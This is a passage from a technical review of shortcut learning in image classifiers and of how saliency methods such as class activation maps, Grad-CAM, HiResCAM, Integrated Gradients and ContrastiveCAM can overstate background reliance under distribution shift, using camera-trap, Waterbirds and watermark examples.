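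Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later rigorously defined the bias and established it for networks with one hidden layer. But simplicity bias explains the use of background only where the background is the simpler feature. That is plausible for a duck on open water, since the water has a fairly uniform colour and texture, but less obvious for a coyote in front of a tangle of branches.

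Once a network has learned a shortcut, further training also does less to teach it anything else. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) describes how the loss flattens on examples that the shortcut already gets right. For two classes and the logarithmic loss, an example's pull on the score equals the probability that the model gives the wrong label. A photograph classified correctly with 99% confidence has a pull of 0.01, and an undecided one has a pull of 0.5, so it takes fifty of the confident photographs to match one undecided photograph. If the bush already identifies most coyotes, those photographs do little to teach the network what a coyote looks like. The network may then simply memorise the few photographs in which the bush is misleading.

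Li, Kumar and Pathak compared ERM with diffusion classifiers, which must model the whole image and so cannot rely on the shortcut alone. When both were trained from scratch on Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 32.2% for ERM and 79.4% for the diffusion classifier. However, Fathi and colleagues' results with Stable Diffusion 2 show that a model of the whole image can still rely on the background. Unlike Fathi and colleagues, Li, Kumar and Pathak trained their diffusion classifier on the task's labelled images.

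The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also affects which features a network relies on. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained at high learning rates relied more on core features and less on spurious ones across a range of datasets, although all the networks minimised the same kind of average loss. In images with a bright core digit and a dim spurious one, Integrated Gradients attributions also favoured the core digit more at high learning rates.

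### Object features in the same network

Networks that rely on the background have often learned features of the object too. In a typical classifier, the earlier layers turn the photograph into a list of feature values, and the last layer multiplies each value by a weight and sums the results for each class. A network can have good features for the bird and still base its score on the water if the last layer gives the water features large weights.

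Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on versions of Waterbirds with different links between bird and background. They took a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet, trained it further with ERM, and tested it on ordinary pictures and on birds against plain grey. The table gives accuracy for the worst group, which in the grey pictures is the bird type with the lower accuracy.

| Training pictures | Ordinary test pictures | Birds on grey |
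|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was given no pictures of waterbirds on land during this training, and it did badly on ordinary test pictures. But when the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as the network trained on grey backgrounds.

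Grey pictures are an imperfect test because a blank area can itself act as a cue, as Kirichenko and colleagues point out for stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. If the digit is missing, the network may treat the empty space as a "1", which has fewer white pixels than a "0". So they also trained a new last layer on the network's features to see whether it could recover the object. When digit and object agreed in 95% or 99% of the training images, the new layer recovered the object almost as well as a network trained on the object alone. When they always agreed, it still recovered the object for pairs of digits and for digits with clothing, even where the original network had misclassified every conflicting image in the worst group. It did not work for digits with vehicles, the pairing with the largest gap in difficulty.

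The same procedure, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting, can repair a classifier. It discards the last layer and trains a new one on a small set of images in which the background no longer predicts the label. On the standard Waterbirds data, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, with the groups weighted as in the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Such a fall is expected when a classifier stops relying on a cue that helps on images like the training ones, as in the two-reading example.

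In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used this procedure to find out what GroupDRO changes in a network. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.6% for GroupDRO and 68.8% for ERM. After they retrained both last layers the same way, GroupDRO scored 90.0% and ERM 91.1%. Across all their datasets, no method designed for robustness beat ERM by more than one or two points after retraining. GroupDRO's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how it weights features rather than from better features for the object.

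In a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM weights each channel in proportion to its weight in the last layer. Retraining the last layer should therefore reduce the water's effect on the label and also dim it in the saliency map, even though the early layers still detect water.

These results don't show that ERM always learns the object well. The Waterbirds networks had a head start from pretraining on ImageNet, which contains many birds. In the from-scratch comparison by Li, Kumar and Pathak, balancing the classes while leaving bird and background correlated gave a worst-group accuracy of 31.6%, about the same as ERM. This tests class balancing more than the features, but it shows that the images used to train a new last layer limit how well it performs.

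Theoretical work is also mixed on whether ERM learns core features. In the model of *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), ERM learns core and spurious features at the same time, and the spurious feature dominates throughout training if its link with the label is stronger. This would explain how a classifier can fail at a new site despite having usable object features. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) instead describes a two-layer convolutional network in which ERM fails to learn the core features, even on fairly simple data.

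Which outcome occurs may depend on how noisy each feature is. *Freeze then Train* (2022) finds that, in a two-layer linear network, ERM's features guarantee good results after retraining only if the core feature is less noisy than the spurious one. Camera-trap images may often fail this condition, since the coyote can be blurred or half hidden while the bush stays sharp. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that, on medical images, retraining the last layer can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

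### Background that does not predict the label

The last row of the Waterbirds table suggests that background can lower accuracy even when it did not predict the label in the training set. The network in that row was trained on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned from those pictures that waterbirds go with water. Its worst-group accuracy was 95.5% on grey backgrounds but only 75.2% on real ones. This evidence is not conclusive, because the network's earlier training on ImageNet may have linked some birds with water.

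Nagarajan and colleagues showed how hard it is to be sure that a background feature is uncorrelated with the label. They tinted photographs of cats and dogs so that most were bluish and a few greenish, with no link between tint and species. When all the test photographs were greenish, a ResNet's accuracy fell by about 20% or more. The researchers traced the fall to a correlation, invisible to people, between species and one component of the difference between two colour channels.

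Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, went further and proved that a network can learn background features that are completely independent of the label. Their model builds each image from many separate features, each a unit vector $m_j$ at right angles to the others. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and every feature has a random strength $z_j$ between 0 and 1:

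$$x=\sum_{j\in\text{core}} y\,z_j m_j+\sum_{j\in\text{background}} z_j m_j.$$

Core features change sign with the label, while background features have the same distribution in both classes. "Background" here means any feature that does not predict the label, so it could include the lighting on the coyote's fur as well as the bushes around it. In the shifted test images, the core features are unchanged and the background strengths lie between $-1$ and 0. A classifier could do perfectly well using only the core features.

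The network has two layers. Each of its $m$ units, or neurons, multiplies the image by a weight vector $w_k$ and applies the ReLU, so it is switched off when the result is negative. The score is the sum

$$h(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{m} a_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w_k,x\rangle),$$

with each $a_k$ fixed at random to $+1/m$ or $-1/m$. Call the class $y=+1$ "coyote" and the other "bobcat". Neurons with a positive $a_k$ then raise the coyote score. Training uses the hinge loss, $\max\{1-y\,h(x),0\}$, which is zero once the score is at least 1 on the correct side, together with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

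The proof starts with what Zhang, Zhao and colleagues call activation asymmetry. Some neurons happen to start with a slight preference for the class they support, and training strengthens that preference. By Theorem 4.1, a fixed fraction of the neurons respond to almost all images of one class and almost none of the other after enough training.

The asymmetry matters because each update moves a neuron's weights along the whole image, including its background. For a neuron that supports "coyote", coyote images add to the weights and bobcat images subtract from them. But an image that leaves the neuron switched off has no effect on its weights. Early in training, when almost every image still has some loss, the push on background feature $j$ is therefore proportional to

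$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1_{\text{coyote}}\,\mathbf 1_{\text{active}}\,z_j\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1_{\text{bobcat}}\,\mathbf 1_{\text{active}}\,z_j\big],$$

where each $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a neuron is active on every coyote and no bobcat, and a background feature has an average strength of 0.5 in both classes. Half of the images are coyotes, so the first term is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. The second term is 0 because the neuron is off for every bobcat. The difference is 0.25, so the neuron gains weight on the background feature even though that feature carries no information about the label. The difference is also 0.25 for a core feature with the same average strength. Only coyote images update this neuron, so its updates don't reflect that the background feature is just as common with bobcats.

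In a linear network every neuron responds to every image, so both terms are 0.25 and the push on the background feature is zero. The push on the core feature doubles to 0.5, because that feature changes sign with the label, so the contributions from the two classes add up. This is why the background weights in a linear network stay about as small as they were at the random start (Theorem 4.4). The effect also depends on the background's average strength, and if that were zero, the neuron in the example would get no push from the background.

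Theorem 4.2 shows that after many such updates to the ReLU network, a fixed fraction of the neurons have substantial total weight on both the core and the background features, despite the weight decay. Theorem 4.3 shows that, as a result, the loss is close to zero on images like the training ones but large on shifted images.

The object signal can weaken even when the object doesn't change. Suppose a neuron receives 0.6 from the coyote and 0.4 from the background, for an output of 1.0. If the background's contribution changes to $-0.4$ at a new site, the output falls to 0.2. At $-0.7$ the sum is negative, so the neuron outputs zero and the coyote no longer contributes through it.

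Theorem 4.3 is about loss, and a large loss does not always mean a wrong label. The hinge loss is above zero whenever the score is less than 1 on the correct side, so a network can label every image correctly by a small margin and still have a substantial loss. The theorem therefore allows for cases where the network labels a photograph correctly but the object contributes less to the score than before.

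Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested the theory in simulations with 32 core and 32 background features. The ReLU network's loss soon approached zero on ordinary images and stayed high on shifted ones, while a linear network did well on both. Background features also built up in networks with three other non-linear activation functions, and when the label depended non-linearly on the core features.

### Evidence from deep networks

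To see whether something similar happens in real networks, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used distillation, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher. The teachers were pretrained networks, mostly versions of CLIP, that perform fairly well on shifted images. Each student had the same design as its teacher but started from random weights and learned to reproduce the teacher's feature values on the training images. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on each network's features. If good features were all that mattered, a student that matched its teacher on familiar images should also match it on shifted ones.

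| Dataset and teacher | Teacher, familiar | Student, familiar | Teacher, shifted | Student, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CLIP ResNet-50 | 70.4 | 69.9 | 39.4 | 31.6 |
| ImageNet, CLIP ResNet-50x16 | 80.2 | 79.7 | 60.6 | 48.3 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides), CLIP ViT-B/16 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 92.9 | 89.8 |
| DomainNet (art and photographs), CLIP ResNet-50 | 87.0 | 77.9 | 82.6 | 64.8 |
| iWildCam (camera traps), ImageNet ResNet-50 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 32.5 | 13.8 |

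The figures are percentages of correct labels, except those for iWildCam, which are macro F1 scores and give rare and common species equal weight. The shifted ImageNet figures are averages over five test collections.

The two ImageNet rows are the most informative because the students nearly matched their teachers on familiar images but fell 8 and 12 points behind on shifted ones. The Camelyon17 result shows the same pattern, with a gap of 3 points. The camera-trap result, which is closest to the coyote example, is much harder to interpret because that student was already 17 points behind at familiar sites, so it had failed to imitate its teacher even before any shift. The DomainNet result has the same problem, since its student started 9 points behind.

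The distillation results fit feature contamination, but they do not rule out ordinary background correlations. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain the gap, because any in the teacher's features should affect teacher and student alike. But the student could learn a correlation that the teacher does not use. Suppose the teacher has a feature that responds only to coyotes, and most coyotes in the training images stand near bushes. A student could imitate that feature partly by detecting bushes. It would then match the teacher on the training images and fail at a new site.

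After training, many channels in a ResNet-50 responded strongly to a few classes and hardly at all to the rest, as the theory requires. In the later layers, however, this asymmetry was already present in networks with random weights, so training need not have caused it there. Another test added a brick-red border to every CIFAR-10 photograph, so the border was uncorrelated with class. Pictures of the network's learned filters then showed clear differences in colour. This suggests that deep networks learn some uncorrelated background, but the test did not measure how much that background affects the score.

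Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also made Grad-CAM maps for CLIP and one of its students, using DomainNet images. The student's map was mostly on the object for familiar kinds of image, but put less weight on the object for shifted images. They saw the same pattern when they changed only a picture's style, by controlled amounts. Their explanation is that if background has become part of what activates a channel, a change in background can reduce the channel's activity, and the object fades from the map. A measure of how strongly neurons favour particular classes also fell on shifted images.

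These maps are only a few examples without object masks, and the shifts change how the object looks as well as its surroundings. A sketch of a dog lacks the dog's fur and colour, so the object might fade from the map because the network recognises it less well. The theorems cannot establish why the object fades in maps from deep networks, because they cover only two-layer networks with two classes.

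Feature contamination can help explain why the coyote fades from the map at a new site, but a weaker object signal does not make the background signal positive. In the theoretical model, the neurons have positive weights on the background, and the shift makes the background's values negative. The background then counts against the class that an active neuron supports, so a map that keeps only positive evidence would leave it dark. The branches would light up in a faithful map of positive evidence only if they still raised the coyote score at the new site, as a bush would if it resembled the ones near the coyotes in the training photographs.

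## How a shift enlarges the background's share of the map

A bush can dominate the saliency map at a new site even if it raises the coyote score no more than it did before. In many common networks, the values in the map add up to a fixed multiple of the class score. If the coyote's part of that total falls and the bush's stays the same, the bush's share grows, even though the network's weights have not changed.

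### The map as a rearranged class score

The proof is simplest for networks that average each channel of the last convolutional layer over all positions and then apply one linear layer. ResNets and DenseNets have this design. Let $A_k(u,v)$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $(u,v)$ in a grid of $H$ rows and $W$ columns. Let $w_{kc}$ be the weight from channel $k$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ the bias, a constant that the last layer adds. The class score is

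$$S_c=b_c+\sum_k w_{kc}\,\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}A_k(u,v).$$

The class activation map, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, applies the same weights at each position separately:

$$M_c(u,v)=\sum_k w_{kc}A_k(u,v).$$

Adding up the map over all positions and swapping the order of the sums gives

$$\sum_{u,v}M_c(u,v)=\sum_k w_{kc}\sum_{u,v}A_k(u,v)=HW\,(S_c-b_c).$$

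The map's total is therefore the class score minus its bias, all multiplied by the number of positions. Chapagai and colleagues call the map a spatial rearrangement of the evidence in the score. It shows where the score came from but does not measure the decision independently.

Let $O$ be the sum of $M_c$ over the object's positions, divided by $HW$, and let $B$ be the same quantity for the background. Then $S_c-b_c=O+B$. Setpal and Liu (2026) use this decomposition in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*. If the map has no negative values, the background's share is $B/(O+B)$, which rises whenever $O$ falls and $B$ stays fixed.

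These are positions in the last layer's grid, not pixels. Each position responds to a much larger area of the photograph than its own cell covers, so some of the highlighting on the ground beside a coyote may come from the coyote.

### A fading object and a constant background

In the earlier example with two readings, ERM learned the score $2a+b$ for "coyote" over "bobcat", where $a$ is the object reading and $b$ is the background reading. A typical coyote at a familiar site has $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, so the object contributes 2, the background contributes 0.5, and the background share is 20%. If the animals are harder to see at the new site and the object reading falls to 0.25, the object and background each contribute 0.5, and the background share rises to 50%.

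| Object reading | Object contributes | Background contributes | Background share | Model's probability of "coyote" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 20% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 33% | 82% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 73% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 100% | 62% |

The predicted label is correct in every row, as it was when Li and colleagues' maps marked branches at Location 46.

Distance alone could cause the fall from 1 to 0.25 in a network that averages over positions. A coyote twice as far away is half as tall and half as wide, so it covers a quarter of the positions. If the map's values at those positions stay the same, the coyote's contribution falls to a quarter. Blur and poor light would instead lower the values. Feature contamination, in which a change of background weakens the object's signal, could also lower them.

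The size of the effect depends on how much the model used the background before the shift. If the background share starts at $s$ and the object's contribution shrinks to a fraction $t$ of what it was, the new share is $s/(s+(1-s)t)$. With $t=\tfrac14$, a share of 20% becomes 50%, but a share of 5% becomes only 17%. A map that is mostly background after a moderate loss of object signal therefore suggests that the model was already using the background before the shift. A shift can also lower the background share, as when the new site has no bush and the coyote is as clear as before.

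Whether the model relies more on the background at the new site depends on whether one looks at the score or the probability. Replacing the bush with scenery that has a reading of $-0.5$ lowers the score by 1 at either site. This reduces the probability of "coyote" from 92% to 82% at the familiar site, but from 73% to 50% at the new site, where the label is easier to overturn.

The numbers in this example are invented. To test the explanation on a real network, researchers could take photographs that come with animal masks and blur or darken only the animal, leaving the network and the background pixels unchanged. They would then sum the map's values, including negative ones, separately over the animal and the background. If the explanation is right, the animal's total should fall while the background's total stays roughly constant. Computing the same two totals for ordinary photographs from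 familiar and new sites would show how much of the change in real maps comes from the animal and how much from the background.

The closest existing test is Zhang and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps for restyled pictures, but they did not report these totals. They also used a version of CLIP's ResNet-50, which replaces plain averaging with a more complicated pooling step, so the identity above does not directly apply.

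### Scaling and negative values

Software that displays saliency maps usually divides each map by its own maximum. Suppose the coyote at the familiar site covers four positions that contribute 0.5 each, and the bush covers two that contribute 0.25 each. After scaling, the coyote has full brightness and the bush has half. At the new site the coyote's positions fade to 0.125 each while the bush stays at 0.25, so the bush now has full brightness and the coyote has half. The bush looks twice as bright as before although its contribution is the same, and the scaled map doesn't show that the score has dropped from 2.5 to 1.

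If the coyote had shrunk to a single position contributing 0.5, the background share would also be 50%, but the coyote would still be the brightest part of the map. Dividing a map by its maximum doesn't change the background share, so two maps with the same share can look very different.

Min-max scaling does change the background's share, because it first subtracts the map's lowest value. If a map runs from $-0.1$ to 0.4, a position that contributes nothing is scaled to 20% of full brightness. If one spot drops to $-0.4$, every such position rises to 50%, and most of the background lights up. In *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) found that a few very low values had this effect on a fair number of images. This made localisation, the task of finding the object from the map, somewhat worse on average. On a dataset of bird photographs,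 class activation maps scored 61.1 with min-max scaling and 62.4 with division by the maximum.

Grad-CAM avoids that problem if the ReLU comes before the scaling, because the lowest value is then usually zero. But the ReLU also changes the background's share. Suppose the background's contribution of 0.5 is the sum of $+1$ from the bush and $-0.5$ from a rock that is more common at bobcat sites. Grad-CAM keeps the bush and discards the rock, so the background's share rises from 20% to 33% at the familiar site and from 50% to 67% at the new one. The map's total also no longer matches the score. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because negative regions probably belong to other classes, and they report that maps without it localise objects less well. That supports using the ReLU to find objects, but not to measure how much the background contributed.

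### Enlarging a coarse grid

The last layer of a ResNet-50 has a 7 by 7 grid of cells for a standard 224-pixel photograph, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Enlarging the map to the size of the photograph spreads each cell's value into its neighbours. With bilinear interpolation, the usual method, a single bright cell becomes a peak two cells wide. If a coyote exactly filled one cell and all the evidence came from it, about 44% of the enlarged map's total value would fall outside the animal. If the coyote filled a square of four by four cells and the evidence were spread evenly over it, about 12% would fall outside.

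Enlarging the map therefore raises the background's share when the animal is distant, on top of any rise caused by the animal contributing less. Researchers can reduce this error by computing the share on the original grid, but they then need a mask that labels each cell as object or background, and many cells contain both. A finer grid also helps. Zhou and colleagues removed layers from several networks to get a grid of 13 by 13 or 14 by 14, and found that the maps located objects better. GoogLeNet's localisation error fell from 60.1% to 56.4%, although its classification became slightly worse.

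### Averaged gradients and HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose skipping Grad-CAM's averaging step and multiplying each activation by its own gradient:

$$H_c(u,v)=\sum_k\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(u,v)}\,A_k(u,v).$$

Suppose a network's last layer has a separate weight for every channel at every position, and the image has only two positions, a coyote's leg and a branch. One channel has an activation of 1 at both, with a weight of $+3$ at the leg and $-1$ at the branch. HiResCAM gives the leg 3 and the branch $-1$, which is what each adds to the score. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 1 and gives both positions a value of 1, so the branch looks like evidence for "coyote" although it lowered the score.

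Draelos and Carin prove that the values in a HiResCAM map add up to the class score minus its bias for any convolutional network that ends in one linear layer. They also prove that Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and the class activation map are identical, up to a constant factor, when the network averages over positions before that layer, because the gradient is then the same at every position and averaging it changes nothing. Li and colleagues used a ResNet-50, which in its standard form averages over positions. If they took the map from the last convolutional layer, gradient averaging cannot have caused it to highlight the branches at Location 46.

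Where Grad-CAM and HiResCAM differ, Grad-CAM's averaging does not seem to push maps towards the background in general. Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of everyday photographs, using two networks modified so that they no longer averaged over positions. For most classes, people who saw the maps side by side more often judged the Grad-CAM highlight both larger and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM also overlapped the object masks slightly better. Averaging can hide a network's use of background, as in one example where Grad-CAM marked only a potted plant while HiResCAM showed that the network had also used other parts of the picture. It can also highlight background that the network did not use. In chest scans, Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall for two lung findings where HiResCAM marked the lungs.

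### The baseline in Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients needs a baseline image, and the choice of baseline can determine which region the map highlights, even though the method does not use a coarse grid or average over positions. For example, a model might take two pixels as input, one on the animal and one on a branch, and compute its coyote score as the branch's brightness minus the animal's. In a photograph with a dark animal (0.1) and a bright branch (0.8), the score is 0.7.

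| Baseline | Credit to the animal | Credit to the branch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| White | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.7 |

With a black baseline, only the branch has positive attribution, and with a white baseline, only the animal does. Each map adds up to the change in score from its own baseline, so completeness gives no reason to prefer either one.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black baseline because it represents the absence of any object. They note that random noise would also work, but that black may give cleaner edges. Later work found that a black baseline can hide the object because it gives dark pixels little attribution. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects it for photographs of skin cancer, because a dark colour is an important sign of melanoma. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with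 SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) adds that most networks have seen nothing like an entirely black image. If a new camera takes darker pictures of its animals, a black baseline could make them fade from the map only because they are darker.

Any baseline of a single colour has the same weakness for pixels of that colour. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) therefore introduces expected gradients, which averages the attributions over many baselines taken from a dataset. This removes the weakness tied to one colour, but it may cause a different problem under a shift. If the baselines come from the old sites, each pixel's attribution depends on how it differs from the old photographs, and much of what differs at a new site is scenery.

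### Maps for a wrong prediction

Each map describes the score of one class, and users usually look at the map for the predicted class. When the prediction is wrong, that map shows the evidence for the wrong class, which may be elsewhere in the image. In an example from Selvaraju and colleagues, a network misclassified a photograph of a volcano as "sandbar". The map for "sandbar" highlighted the foreground, while the map for "volcano" highlighted the volcano, so the network had detected the volcano but scored "sandbar" higher. Even related classes can have different maps. Zhou and colleagues found that, for a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round top and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat part below.

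The model makes more errors at new sites, so a set of maps for predicted classes will include more maps for wrong classes. The set's average background share could rise even if every map for the correct class stayed the same. Comparing maps for the correct class at both kinds of site avoids this, as does comparing only photographs that the model labelled correctly.

### Maps that softmax cannot tell apart

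Even a map that adds up exactly to the class score can overstate the background, because a class score means little by itself. Classifiers turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_c=\frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}.$$

Adding the same number to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. They depend only on the differences between scores.

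The maps have the same ambiguity. Suppose the coyote map has 2 on the object and 0.5 on the background, and the bobcat map is zero everywhere. The probability of "coyote" is then 92%. Adding 1.5 to the background in both maps raises the coyote map's background share from 20% to 50%, but the probability stays at 92%. Subtracting 0.5 from the background in both original maps lowers the share to zero, again without changing the probability. Setpal and Liu prove that adding any one map to the HiResCAM maps of all classes leaves every probability unchanged.

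*Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) shows that adding a constant $\delta$ to the weights from channel $i$ to every class changes each class activation map by $\delta A_i(u,v)$ without changing the probabilities. If the channel detects branches, a positive $\delta$ makes branches brighter in the map of every class. A large negative $\delta$ can make a region that counted in favour of a class appear to count against it.

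In ordinary networks, the shared part of the maps seems to be small. In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) tested a version of Grad-CAM that subtracts the average score of the other classes before computing the gradient. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, the resulting maps were almost identical to standard Grad-CAM maps, with an average squared difference below 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

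The way ERM trains the last layer probably explains this. For one photograph, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight from channel $k$ to class $c$ is $(p_c-y_c)$ times the channel's average activation, where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both $p_c$ and $y_c$ sum to 1 over the classes, so these gradients sum to zero. Gradient descent therefore doesn't change a channel's average weight across classes, which usually starts close to zero, and weight decay shrinks it further. The average of all the class maps is then nearly blank.

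Subtracting the strongest rival's score changed the maps much more than subtracting the average score did. The mean squared difference from Grad-CAM ranged from 0.031 to 0.094, and the upper figure corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.3 on the same scale. The image regions that raise the score for "coyote" above that of a typical class can thus differ from the regions that raise it above the score for "bobcat".

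### ContrastiveCAM

Setpal and Liu remove the ambiguity by subtracting one class's HiResCAM map from another's:

$$C_{c,j}(u,v)=H_c(u,v)-H_j(u,v).$$

Anything added to every class's map cancels. In the example, the coyote-minus-bobcat map has 2 on the object and 0.5 on the background, whichever version of the two maps one starts from. For a network whose last layer has no biases, these difference maps also determine the probability exactly:

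$$p_c=\frac{1}{\sum_j \exp\big(-\sum_{u,v}C_{c,j}(u,v)\big)}.$$

With two classes this is $1/(1+e^{-2.5})$, or 92%. A two-class model with a single output needs no correction, because its one score is already a difference.

A network with 1,000 classes has 999 such maps for every prediction, so Setpal and Liu also define a single summary map, the map for class $c$ minus the average map over all classes. This summary can miss background that favours one class over another. Suppose a network has only three classes, and a bush contributes 1 to "coyote", 0 to "bobcat" and 2 to "deer". The average is 1, so the bush does not appear in the summary map for "coyote", although it favours "coyote" over "bobcat" and "deer" over "coyote".

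ContrastiveCAM also does not prevent the background share from rising when the object reading weakens. When that reading falls to 0.25 in the example, the coyote-minus-bobcat map has a value of 0.5 on both the object and the background, so the background share rises from 20% to 50%, as before.

Setpal and Liu used the summary map to measure the background's share of the attribution in ResNet-50 networks with standard training. Their measure uses the absolute values of negative attributions, so it includes background that counts as evidence against the class. They computed it on the usual 7 by 7 grid and on a 14 by 14 grid, for which they changed one layer of the network and retrained it.

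| Test images | 7 by 7 grid | 14 by 14 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, with every training bird on its usual background | 46.1% | 58.8% |
| Spawrious (generated pictures of dogs in varied settings) | 44.8% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet-BG (ImageNet objects on replaced backgrounds) | 31.8% | 28.3% |
| Hard-ImageNet (15 classes with strong background cues) | 68.5% | 66.5% |

The finer grid raised the background's share on two benchmarks and lowered it on two, so coarse cells are probably not the main source of the background attribution here. The modified networks may also have learned different features, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of cell size. The figures are averages over each benchmark's test images, so they do not show how much of the background attribution comes from the shift.

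## Highlighted background that the model does not rely on

A saliency map can highlight background that contributes little to the class score because of how the photograph looks, how the attribution method works or how the network is built. Watermarks make a good test case because researchers can add one to any photograph and choose whether it predicts the label.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

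Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran this test on 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. They made three versions of the data. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark, a pale, translucent logo near the top of the picture. In the balanced version, half of each species had the watermark, so it did not predict the label. The third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version.

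The table gives each group's AUROC, the percentage of the time a network ranks a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training data | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

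The confounded networks relied on the watermark, since they did much worse once it stopped predicting the label. The balanced networks did about equally well on all three tests, so the watermark seems to have had little net effect on their output.

A faithful map should therefore assign much more importance to the watermark in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones. Clark and colleagues checked this with five attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, Deconvolution and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Deconvolution is an older method that resembles the input gradient but passes only positive signals back through the network. LRP starts from the class score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels.

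They put the watermark on every test photograph and measured its enrichment, the share of attribution inside a region divided by the share of the image the region covers. An enrichment of 2 means the watermark's pixels got twice the attribution of an average pixel. The figures below are averages over cats and dogs.

| Attribution method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training |
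|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

Without the watermark, the same area of the same photographs had an enrichment of about 1.0 to 1.2. A simple edge filter, which uses no classifier, gave the watermark an enrichment of 1.7.

Across the three kinds of training, the presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in enrichment, depending on the method. The difference between confounded and balanced training explained only 2% or 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods can barely distinguish a watermark that carried information about the label from one that did not.

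The 3% figure makes the methods look somewhat worse than they are. The calculation pooled photographs with and without the watermark, so the large effect of adding one inflated the total variation. The reported means and standard errors imply that, among watermarked photographs alone, whether training was confounded or balanced explains roughly 9% to 19% of the variation. If the scores are close to normally distributed, a map from the confounded networks would have higher enrichment than one from the balanced networks about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time, compared with half by chance. The difference is real, but nobody could detect it from a single map with a bright watermark.

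### Watermarks that are new to the network

With every method, the watermark got more attribution in networks trained without watermarks than in the other networks. This case is the closest to an OOD photograph, where something unfamiliar appears in the scene.

The maps of these networks may be partly right. The networks' AUROC fell from 89.8 on plain photographs to 87.1 when half of the photographs had watermarks, so the watermark was changing their output. It fell further, to 84.7, when the watermarks were mostly on dogs, which suggests that on average the watermark pushed the score towards "cat". Clark and colleagues judge a map by whether the marked feature carries information about the label, so they count crediting an unfamiliar watermark as a mistake, even though the map may correctly show what the network relies on. They had every test photograph with and without the watermark, so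 they could have compared the change in the class score with the attribution, but they do not report this.

The balanced networks are therefore better evidence that saliency maps can highlight something the model does not rely on. The watermark hardly affected these networks' performance, yet four of the five methods gave it about 1.7 times the average attribution.

### Brightness and the choice of zero

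Part of the highlight appears because some methods give brighter pixels more attribution. Integrated Gradients, for example, scales a pixel's attribution by its brightness when it uses its default black baseline. The logo raised a pixel's brightness from 0.4 to between 0.76 and 0.88, according to the blending formula that Clark and colleagues used. This would roughly double the pixel's attribution if the gradient stayed the same.

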